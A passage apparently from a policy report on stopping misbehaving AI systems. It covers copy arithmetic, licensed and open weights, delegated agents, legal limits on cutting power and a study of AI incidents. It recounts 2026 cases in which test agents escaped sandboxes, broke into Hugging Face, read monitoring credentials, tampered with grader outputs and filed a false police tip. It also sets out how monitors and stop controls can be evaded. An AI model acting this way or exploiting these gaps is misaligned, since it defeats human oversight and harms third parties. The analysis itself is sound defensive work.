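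Britain also depends on switches that other governments control. ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security* reports a survey by the technology company Proton in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. One commentator it quotes considers a British kill switch a good first step, but only if the government also buys more technology made in Britain. Proton sells European alternatives to American services, so it has a commercial interest in such worries. But the June order showed that a decision in Washington could end access for British users within hours.

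Three days before the refusal, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against national-security risks. The government's own amendments to the bill, in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), contain one power that could serve as a partial stop. The Secretary of State could order an organisation that carries out an essential activity to disable, remove or stop using a supplier's goods or services if they posed a risk to national security. The amendments do not mention AI, but the wording is broad enough to cover an AI service that helps run an electricity network.

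Such an order goes to the user, not the supplier, so it would work even if the model ran on servers in another country. It would stop a British electricity network from acting on the model's instructions but leave the model running for everyone else. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the Secretary of State normally has to consult both the user and the supplier and allow a reasonable time for compliance. The Secretary of State may skip the consultation on national security grounds, but the procedure seems better suited to removing a risky supplier than to halting an agent that is doing more damage every minute.

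## Whether every copy can be reached

A stop control works only on instances that somebody controls, so sceptics argue that it is least reliable in the emergencies where people would need it most. Anyone who has the weights can copy them to another machine, whose owner may be unknown, unwilling to help or unaware of the copy. If the copies can also multiply, as in Papernot's example of a worm, defenders have to stop all of them at almost the same time, because any copy left running can replace the rest. Sceptics therefore think effort should go into preventing the spread, which avoids the need to track down copies later.

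How far the argument holds depends on who controls the copies. Four cases differ in this respect:

- One operator runs many instances.
- A developer has licensed its weights to other firms, which run them on their own or rented machines.
- The weights are public, so anyone can download and run them.
- An agent has handed parts of its work to other agents, which may belong to other companies.

### The arithmetic of copies

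Suppose defenders stop each copy with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all n copies is then pⁿ. Even a stop control that rarely fails on a single copy will probably miss at least one when there are many copies.

| Number of copies | Chance of stopping all of them if p is 99% | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 10 |

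To have a 99% chance of stopping all 1,000, defenders could afford to fail with only about one copy in 100,000.

A stop that misses ten of 1,000 copies is a minor problem if the copies cannot multiply, because staff can go back for the ten. But if those ten double in number every day, there will be 1,000 again in less than a week.

Copies that multiply turn the problem into a race. Suppose their number grows by a fraction g each day, and defenders then remove a fraction s. The number the next day is today's number multiplied by

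(1 + g) × (1 − s).

The number of copies falls only if this is less than 1, which requires s to be greater than g/(1 + g). If the copies double every day, g is 1 and defenders have to remove more than half of them daily.

| Share removed each day, if copies double daily | Daily change | Copies after 10 days, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Up 20% | About 6,200 |
| 50% | None | 1,000 |
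| 60% | Down 20% | About 110 |
| 90% | Down 80% | Almost certainly none |

Defenders therefore have to keep removing copies faster than the copies multiply, but they do not have to reach every copy at the same moment, contrary to what the sceptics suppose. They may still be unable to remove copies that fast. If a program doubles every hour, they would have to find and stop more than half of the copies every hour.

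Even when copying is faster than removal, a single surviving copy may be removed before it spreads. Suppose copying happens twice as fast as removal, so each copy has a 2/3 chance of being copied before it is removed and a 1/3 chance of being removed first. Let x be the chance that one survivor and all its descendants eventually disappear. Then x = 1/3 + (2/3)x², because after a copying both copies' lines have to die out. The relevant solution is x = 1/2. With ten survivors, the chance that every line dies out is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A sweep that leaves one copy instead of ten therefore makes it much more likely that all copies will disappear, even if its success rate is only slightly higher.

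### One command for a whole fleet

The 0.004% figure holds only if the copies are independent, and they often are not. If a single command goes to all 1,000 copies and works 99% of the time, the chance of stopping them all is 99%.

On 11 November 2026, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted freeway driving by Waymo's driverless taxis, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard.

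California's order did not apply in other states, but Waymo voluntarily paused freeway rides there as well. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the cars had used freeways: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

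Waymo decides where all of its cars may drive, so nobody had to track them down one by one. A company that hosts a model can withdraw it from every customer in the same way.

The pause stopped the behaviour but did not fix the fault. The department had already restricted Waymo earlier in the year, after similar incidents in May. The company had taken corrective steps, but its cars entered construction zones again. Still, because one operator was in charge, the second stop was no harder to carry out than the first.

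### When failures come together

Relying on one command also means that in the 1% of cases where it fails, all 1,000 copies keep running, whereas separate attempts would have stopped about 990 of them. A single faulty update to the stop control, or an attacker who disables it, could cause this.

Some copies can also be harder to reach than others. Suppose 990 of 1,000 copies run at cloud companies that cooperate fully, and the other ten run in a country whose government refuses to help. The average success rate is again 99%, but the chance of stopping all 1,000 is zero. Repeating the sweep does not help, because the copies still running after the first sweep are the ones it cannot reach.

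An attempt to stop one copy may make the others harder to stop. If copies exchange messages, one going silent could alert the others, and a capable agent might respond by moving or hiding. Stopping copies one at a time gives the rest the most warning, which is the best reason for trying to stop them all at once, even when the arithmetic does not strictly require it.

### Weights in another firm's hands

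A developer that licenses its model's weights to another firm may lose the ability to stop the copies that firm runs. In a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a leading closed model, adapts them for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

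Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates extra credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can use. It then extracts payments described as consulting fees, while falsified logs hide the activity from the firm's monitoring.

This agent can be hard to stop even without thousands of copies. Colgan and colleagues list six steps people could take against it, from most precise to most disruptive, and give a reason each might fail.

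| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer or the firm using the system | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials, voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
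| 4. Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, the data centre's landlord | Many private parties have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid power | The electricity company, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

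There is already some evidence of failure at the first two steps. Colgan and colleagues report signs that agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and that agents have obtained and used accounts unknown to their operators.

If each of the six steps failed 20% of the time, independently of the others, all six would fail together only about once in 15,600 cases. But a capable system could cause several failures at once, for example by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown, or by compromising the computers that would carry the order. Colgan and colleagues conclude that simultaneous failure is "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange", rather than bad luck. In the invented case, the falsified logs defeat the first step and delay all the rest, because nobody knows there is anything to stop.

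Developers could close part of the gap when they license the weights. They could require the other firm to maintain its own stop control, name a contact who can be reached at any hour, and halt the agent on request. They could also design the licensed software to shut down if it stops receiving a keep-alive signal. But a firm that holds the weights could run them with other software that needs no signal, so these measures would work better with a careless firm than a dishonest one.

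### Why cutting the power is a weak backstop

Colgan and colleagues find that quickly cutting power to an AI system would be hard even in a fairly easy case, where the system is moderately dangerous and runs on hardware that people can identify. They concentrate on American law and on places that run models for users. They think the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts if private firms refuse to act.

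One paper identifies five problems that could defeat an order to cut the power, including the difficulty of locating the agent, backup power on the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Locating an agent is hard partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run it are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it. A regulator with a list of every large training centre might still not know where to cut the power.

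Backup power is a more familiar problem. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM, the grid operator for 13 American states and Washington, D.C., had its largest transfer of demand to backup power on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026) reports in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* that about 3,800 megawatts switched over after a fault on one transmission line in the area served by the company Dominion.

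Data centres in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid automatically when the line failed. According to PJM, the sudden loss of 2,970 megawatts of demand raised the grid's voltage, which led another group of data centres to disconnect. An order to cut off many large sites at once could disturb the grid in a similar way, so the grid operator would need to prepare for it. Even then, the servers might keep running throughout.

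Existing emergency powers were not designed to stop computers. During a heat wave in summer 2026, the US Energy Department allowed the grid operator PJM to make data centres use their own backup generators as a last resort before blackouts. The department estimated unused backup capacity at more than 35 gigawatts nationwide, enough for about 26 million homes (Gil, 2026, *Energy Department Wants Data Centers to Stop Draining the Grid*). Such an order relieves the grid but leaves the AI system running. PJM also said in August that it had no authority of its own to curtail power to these sites, according to a Reuters report reproduced on Slashdot.

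To stop a site with backup power, somebody has to cut the grid connection and also shut down the generators and batteries, which normally requires getting the operator's help or sending people into the building. A willing operator can switch off the servers directly, so cutting the grid connection is most useful against an operator who refuses to help. But that operator can keep the generators running for as long as the fuel lasts.

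Legal obstacles could take longer to overcome than technical ones. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. If the number of copies doubled every day and the order for the first building took three days, one copy would have become eight.

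Colgan and colleagues exclude agents that can set themselves up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown, and they accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on them. Their findings are all the more worrying because they concern cases where copying is not the main problem. But much of what they describe is a gap in the law that Congress could fill. Their paper is weaker evidence against physical stops in general, since an operator who wants to stop a system can do so without any of these legal procedures.

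### Weights that anyone can download

By December 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only months behind the strongest models available to the public. An open-weight model's developer can remove the download page, which may slow new copying, but cannot recall the files people already have.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over other people's copies, but whoever runs each copy can still control it. If the manufacturer ran its purchasing agent on a downloaded model in its own server room, its staff could still stop it, and might find it easier because they would not have to call anyone. Stopping a copy becomes difficult when the person running it wants the harm to continue or does not know the copy is there.

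Large models are also hard to hide. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs about a terabyte of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most copies of the largest models therefore probably run in data centres, where an operator can switch them off. Smaller models can run on a laptop, and the size needed for a given level of ability has tended to fall, so capable models may become easier to hide. A licensing mechanism built into chips could in principle stop open-weight models too, but only those running on chips that have it.

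Whether every copy can be reached also depends on what was copied. An agent's program, instructions and saved memory may fit in a small file, which is much easier to spread than a terabyte of weights. But if a thousand copies of the program all send their requests to one hosted model, that model's developer can stop them all, whoever owns the computers they run on.

An agent that can switch to an open-weight model can escape this control. It might work less well afterwards, but the original developer could no longer stop it. Open-weight models can therefore weaken a stop control for a closed model, even if the closed model's weights have not leaked.

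In test environments, evaluators have seen models carry out many, and sometimes all, of the steps needed to copy themselves to another machine. These results do not establish that models could keep doing so on real networks against defenders.

### Work handed on to other agents

An agent can leave work running on other machines without copying itself. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, give the example of an agent writing a financial report. It asks one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures and another to analyse the trends, then combines the results. These agents may come from different companies and run on different models. No list of copies would include them all, and withdrawing one model might stop only one of them.

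Stopping one agent does not necessarily stop the agents it has given work to. Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent has asked a broker's agent to buy steel whenever the price falls below a certain level. Ending the purchasing agent's session may prevent it from sending new instructions, but the broker's agent can go on buying under the instructions it already has.

Tomašev and colleagues call the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such groups a "problem of many hands", and warn that centralised oversight may be impossible. They propose that agents deal with one another in controlled markets, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information through approved gateways, and a person would check actions such as payments before they took effect. The markets would keep records that auditors could follow.

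To support a stop, the records would need to show which tasks an agent had delegated, to which agents, and what those agents had delegated in turn. A missing entry hides more agents the nearer it is to the top of the chain. If the first agent delegates to three others, each of those to three more, and each of those to another three, there are 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 agents below the first. If the record omits one of the first three, anyone relying on it to stop the agents would miss that agent and the 12 below it, whereas omitting an agent at the bottom would hide only that agent.

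Delegated tasks could also depend on a keep-alive signal. Suppose each agent has permission to work for ten minutes at a time, and can renew the permission of the agents directly below it only while its own is valid. If somebody halts the top agent, the agents one level down stop within ten minutes, those two levels down within twenty, and those three levels down within thirty. In the steel example, the broker's agent would stop buying soon after the purchasing agent stopped, even if the staff had never heard of the broker.

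Every company in the chain would have to support such a scheme, because one that ignored the expiry would break the chain for everything below it. An agent could also pass work outside the market, for instance by hiring a person or opening an account with an outside service. Tomašev and colleagues treat their market as one of four layers of protection, alongside safeguards on each agent, monitoring and regulation. They expect the layers to be robust if their failures are largely uncorrelated, but a capable adversary would try to break that condition in the six steps above. Their framework is designed for a large network of agents that does not yet exist, so there is little evidence about how complete the records would be.

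### Stopping copies everywhere at once

If copies have already spread around the world, the remaining options are drastic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. It assumes an extreme case in which a globally spreading AI system threatens a catastrophe.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and could damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the Earth's land. It is very uncertain whether this would disable the right computers. A building with metal walls and no windows can weaken the pulse tenfold, and large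 data centres may have similar shielding.

The pulse would be more likely to damage the power grid, which people depend on at least as much as the AI system does. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and respond in kind. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for using this option could be met, and points out that if defenders knew where the copies were, cutting the power locally would do less harm.

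Shutting down the internet is less violent but probably no more complete. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew these announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control nearly all of those companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
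- **Names.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its root servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Saved copies of the records would keep many names working for about a day, however, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Physical links.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points in all, as well as private cables and satellites, so some traffic would find another way through.

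Any of these measures could interrupt payments, emergency services and industrial control systems. They would also contain the AI system without removing it, and people would have to find the copies without the internet. A shutdown slows both the copying of the system and the removal of copies, so it could leave defenders no better off.

Vermeer's remaining option is to use other AI tools. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would look for the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are still speculative. A hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to run on machines it had broken into.

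Both kinds of tool would have to break into other people's machines and spread across them, so defenders would be releasing a second program that could run out of control. Vermeer would ideally give the vermin a kill switch, but notes that the rogue system might find and use it. Humans might have to loosen their control over a hunter for it to win, which might make it hard to stop afterwards.

These are good reasons not to count on a last-minute global stop. But Vermeer deliberately left out local measures and anything that needed long negotiations, so they do not rule out many local stops that governments and companies have planned together. He argues that agreements made before a crisis could allow quick local, regional and national responses, with less damage than a single global one. He also told Hall that local action could be enough for the kinds of incident seen so far.

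### Preventing the spread

Vermeer concludes that the lack of good global options makes prevention especially important, as the sceptics also argue. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the latter, he recommends investing now in resilience to restrict what an AI system could attack.

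Model weights are large, so defenders can slow their transfer out of a data centre by limiting outgoing traffic. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to leave at 10 gigabits a second, but more than nine days if the operator limits the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second. Text takes up little space, so the limited connection can still carry a great many answers to users. The limit would not prevent somebody from carrying the weights out on a disk, and it does nothing about weights that are already public or about an agent whose program is small.

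Prevention also helps people stop the copies that do get out. If better security on ordinary computers cut a self-copying agent's growth from 100% a day to 10%, defenders could reduce the number of copies by removing just over 9% of them each day, instead of more than half. They would also have more time to find each one. The sceptics are right that no switch can be relied on to reach every copy, but missing a few matters less when the copies spread slowly.

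## Whether people notice and act in time

Slowing a system's spread gives people more time to stop it, but that helps only if somebody notices the harm and acts. Perez has the broadest evidence on how often this happens. He used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 incidents to develop a set of questions, which he then applied to the other 1,400.

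Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the incidents. Perez set his rules for resolving their disagreements before applying the rules to the whole collection, but he had already seen how the models disagreed on 200 incidents.

### How often anybody stopped the system

Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Apologies, later repairs, lawsuits and withdrawing a system after the harm is complete do not count as stops. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident counts as having no stop.

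This line seems hard to draw consistently. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and Perez counts that as a stop, presumably because the testing would otherwise have continued.

People and institutions made most of the 241 stops. Private organisations, usually the developer or the user, made 76. For example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of release because it was producing racist messages. Government agencies made 58 stops, courts 41, and platforms or cloud companies 34. Only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch.

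Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. He found that a stop was possible in principle in every case. In 340 cases, somebody could have used an existing stop but did not. In the other 632, either the technology or the legal authority for a stop was missing.

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority was missing | Technology was missing | Share missing authority |
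|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from information, such as defamation | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |

COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, is a typical case of missing authority. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, and defendants challenged it in court. Switching it off would have been technically easy, but no institution had the job of suspending it. By contrast, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry in 2016 and its driver died, the car could not recognise the danger in time, so authority to stop it would not have helped.

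The split by autonomy is even sharper, with authority missing in 87% of the cases involving systems that were not agents but in only 14% of those involving agents. Perez counts a system as an agent if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, which includes driverless cars and patrolling robots. Of the 30 agents that lacked a technical means of stopping, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents. The finding is therefore better evidence about braking a car in time than about halting software such as a manufacturer's purchasing agent.

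More autonomous systems were also more likely to be stopped at all. The share stopped was 32% for agents, 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for the rest, and the pattern held when Perez controlled for the type of harm. People may be warier of autonomous machines, or such machines may cause more alarming incidents. Perez's data cannot separate these explanations.

Perez found only two incidents out of 1,213 in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it.

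### Limits of the incident record

The database contains only publicly reported incidents, and a fault that somebody stops quickly and quietly is unlikely to become one. The 80% figure therefore does not show how often people fail to stop misbehaving AI systems. If there were four unreported stops for every incident Perez studied, the true share without a stop would be 972 out of 6,065, or 16%. Nobody knows how many unreported stops there are, so the study is better evidence about what goes wrong when a harm becomes public than about how common such failures are.

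Using language models as coders adds some uncertainty. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60%. They could also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 incidents where they agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult or important, and changed the coding of five. The models agreed less often about how autonomous a system was than about what stopped it, so he treats his findings on autonomy with caution.

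The main result looks fairly robust to these problems. It holds when Perez uses only the incidents on which both models agreed, and resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%. The division between missing authority and missing technology is less robust. Perez chose to count deepfakes and similar material spread through online platforms as cases of missing legal authority, although he accepts that platforms cannot reliably screen such material in advance. A reader who gives that difficulty more weight would count many cases as missing technology instead.

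### Who stopped the Hugging Face intrusion

Perez's questions cover whether a stop happened but not how long it took. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case for measuring how long a stop takes, because OpenAI and Hugging Face later published detailed timelines. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

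OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 shows that its staff had several opportunities to intervene before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about agents in a hacking test, and on-call staff let the test continue |
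| 5–7 July | OpenAI investigated an outage, took the affected service offline, repaired it and resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, whose staff cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alarm led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |

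The clearest missed chance was the decision on 27 June, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted. The responders had correctly traced the alarm to agents that were exchanging messages and moving through OpenAI's network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI interrupted the tests in early July, after the agents' heavy use of a shared software service crashed it. Staff revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by a different route just after midnight UTC on 8 July. The pause had worked, but OpenAI ended it before anyone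 had combined what different teams knew.

Hugging Face had to stop the attack from its own side. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses language models to sort real threats from the many harmless signals in its security data, and that this system flagged the intrusion. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. That would mean Hugging Face detected the attack on about 11 July, the day of the first break-in.

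The attack continued for two days after it was detected. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several of the company's security tools produced warnings, but nobody raised their priority or combined them while the attack was under way. The break-in also began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access.

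The defenders also had trouble with their own AI tools. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Staff then ran an open-weight Chinese model on their own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

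Finding the source of the attack took much longer than ending it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers from a set of stolen credentials that both companies had found in separate investigations.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

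An alarm went off at OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July. Agents in a further test were breaking into the company's research systems, some of them using secrets that earlier agents had left behind. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alarm.

The agents kept working throughout. At 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. At 16:48 one agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted shortly before 01:00 the next day. A stop within an hour of the alarm would have prevented all of this.

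At least one of the models involved stayed in use after the tests were halted. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything that used the family of research models mainly responsible. On 29 July, ten days after the alarm, staff found another version still in light use and shut that down too. OpenAI controlled all of these machines and was looking for the models, so the delay shows that a company's own list of running systems can be incomplete.

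### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since changed how its staff respond. It now runs monitors that read a model's written reasoning and check its actions during training and testing. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it, and developing a tool that can halt every test of a given kind across the company.

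On 27 June, on-call staff in effect decided that the agents' behaviour was not serious enough to justify stopping the test. Under the new rule, they would instead have had to decide whether the alarm was false. The alarm was accurate because the agents were moving through the network, so a severe alert of that kind would have required a pause. On 19 July, if staff had been paged when the alarm went off, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

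The rule can fail if the monitor doesn't class a serious alert as severe, or if people lift the pause before they understand the problem. OpenAI made the second mistake with its restart on 7 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the current version of the monitor, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. That made the test easier than catching a new attack, which may look different.

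The company is working on a system that automatically ends a test if nobody answers the page within a short time. The company eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

People can take far longer to notice a problem when the harm is small. On 18 July 2026, the day before OpenAI's alarm, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise in which it invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case.

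According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator, so the spam label had limited the damage long before the police knew of the problem.

Shutting the model down could not have helped once it had sent the form. A person or a program could have intervened just before that by checking the form. In a separate case, an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour it found as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

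Anthropic responded with a much broader stop, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). This is a sensible temporary measure because it doesn't require anyone to predict which website a model will misuse next. But it prevents Anthropic from testing how its models behave on the real internet, which it will need to know before customers use them there.

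Anthropic had already built a narrower automatic stop. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which it published in August, describes a classifier that looks for a model trying to escape a test environment, probing it aggressively or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It might well have missed the false tip, because the model involved was supposed to be using real web pages and was only filling in a form.

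### Which step took longest

The time went on different steps in different cases, as a comparison with Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June also shows.

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face stops the attack | Probably less than a day | Most of two days, including working out what the warnings meant | Cutting network access ended the attack |
| OpenAI stops its tests | A team saw early signs in late May | 22 days from the June alarm to the July stop, apart from the brief pause | Hours for the tests, ten days for the last related model |
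| Philadelphia tip | Up to 81 days | Little to decide, since the act was over | No stop was possible |
| Anthropic withdraws two models | The government's order arrived at a known time | Most of four and a half hours, including preparation | About a minute for one customer |

At OpenAI, deciding to stop took longest. Staff had evidence of the problem for weeks but either did not see what it meant or did not pass it to the people who could act. In Philadelphia, the slowest step was noticing the problem. Carrying out the stop was usually the quickest step, though OpenAI's search for the last models was an important exception.

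Noticing is probably an even bigger problem than these well-known cases suggest, because nobody can write a timeline of a harm that went unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how Anthropic searched its records for cases in which a model under test had reached the open internet by mistake. Anthropic found four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The model had been told it was in a simulation, and nobody had realised it was not.

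### Automatic stops and human decisions

The search also shows why people cannot do all the monitoring. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. A monitor that raised a false alarm on only one transcript in 100,000 would still produce about 4,800 false alarms. Checking each one for half an hour would take 2,400 hours, and the staff would soon expect every alarm to be false. A program that automatically ended those 4,800 tasks would do little harm, since the company could run most of them again.

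The earlier test for whether a stop is worthwhile also shows when to wait for a person. The harm that an automatic pause prevents is h × d, where h is the harm per hour when the alarm is real and d is the number of hours a person needs to reach the right decision. If f is the share of alarms that are false and C is the cost of a needless pause, an automatic pause is better than waiting when

(1 − f) × h × d > f × C.

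Suppose 99 alarms in 100 are false and a needless pause costs $100. If people take five and a half hours to respond, as OpenAI did on 19 July, an automatic pause is worthwhile if a real fault does more than $1,800 of damage an hour. If they take 30 minutes, the threshold rises to $19,800 an hour. Faster responses therefore weaken the case for automatic pauses, except in systems that lose money as fast as Knight Capital's router did.

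The calculation assumes that the person eventually decides correctly. The on-call staff in June did not, and their mistake is a reason to automate the decision, apart from any gain in speed. People on call may be reluctant to interrupt colleagues' work over something that looks odd but harmless, while a program with a fixed threshold would interrupt it whenever the threshold was crossed.

A fixed threshold catches only what its designers anticipated, and a capable agent may learn to stay below it. OpenAI found that the models behind the July attack had sometimes tampered with their outputs to fool the program that graded them, but saw little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The tampering did not affect the logs that OpenAI's monitors read. An automatic stop still needs credentials and machines that the agent cannot reach, because agents have already read a monitoring tool's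 credentials.

There is also little practical experience with automatic cut-offs. They account for only 32 of the stops in Perez's study, and successful ones are among the events least likely to reach the database. For slow harms, such as those from a biased scoring program, speed matters little. Somebody has to weigh evidence and hear objections, and an agency or a court is better suited to that than an automatic threshold.

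The best arrangement for fast systems is probably an automatic pause, after which a person decides whether to resume. The pause should affect as little as possible, such as one test or one agent's access to payments, so that a false alarm does little harm. A person should normally decide whether to withdraw a model from every customer, because a mistaken trigger could interrupt hospitals and businesses around the world. OpenAI's rule is a step towards this arrangement, but it still allows up to half an hour of activity after someone is paged.

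For the manufacturer's purchasing agent, the automatic part could simply block payments after the third identical order. On a Saturday night, the block would take effect before the technician had found the purchasing manager's phone number. The manager could decide on Monday whether the factory needed that much steel, and should have to find out why the agent repeated the order before letting it buy anything else.

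## When stopping does harm or a working control goes unused

Blocking one agent's steel payments over a weekend does the manufacturer little harm, but shutting down a model that hospitals, banks and millions of other users rely on could do a great deal. Some people think a mandatory stop control would do more harm than the systems it guards against, as in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The opposite failure also happens, where nobody uses a working control even though the danger is plain.

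### How likely a disaster has to be

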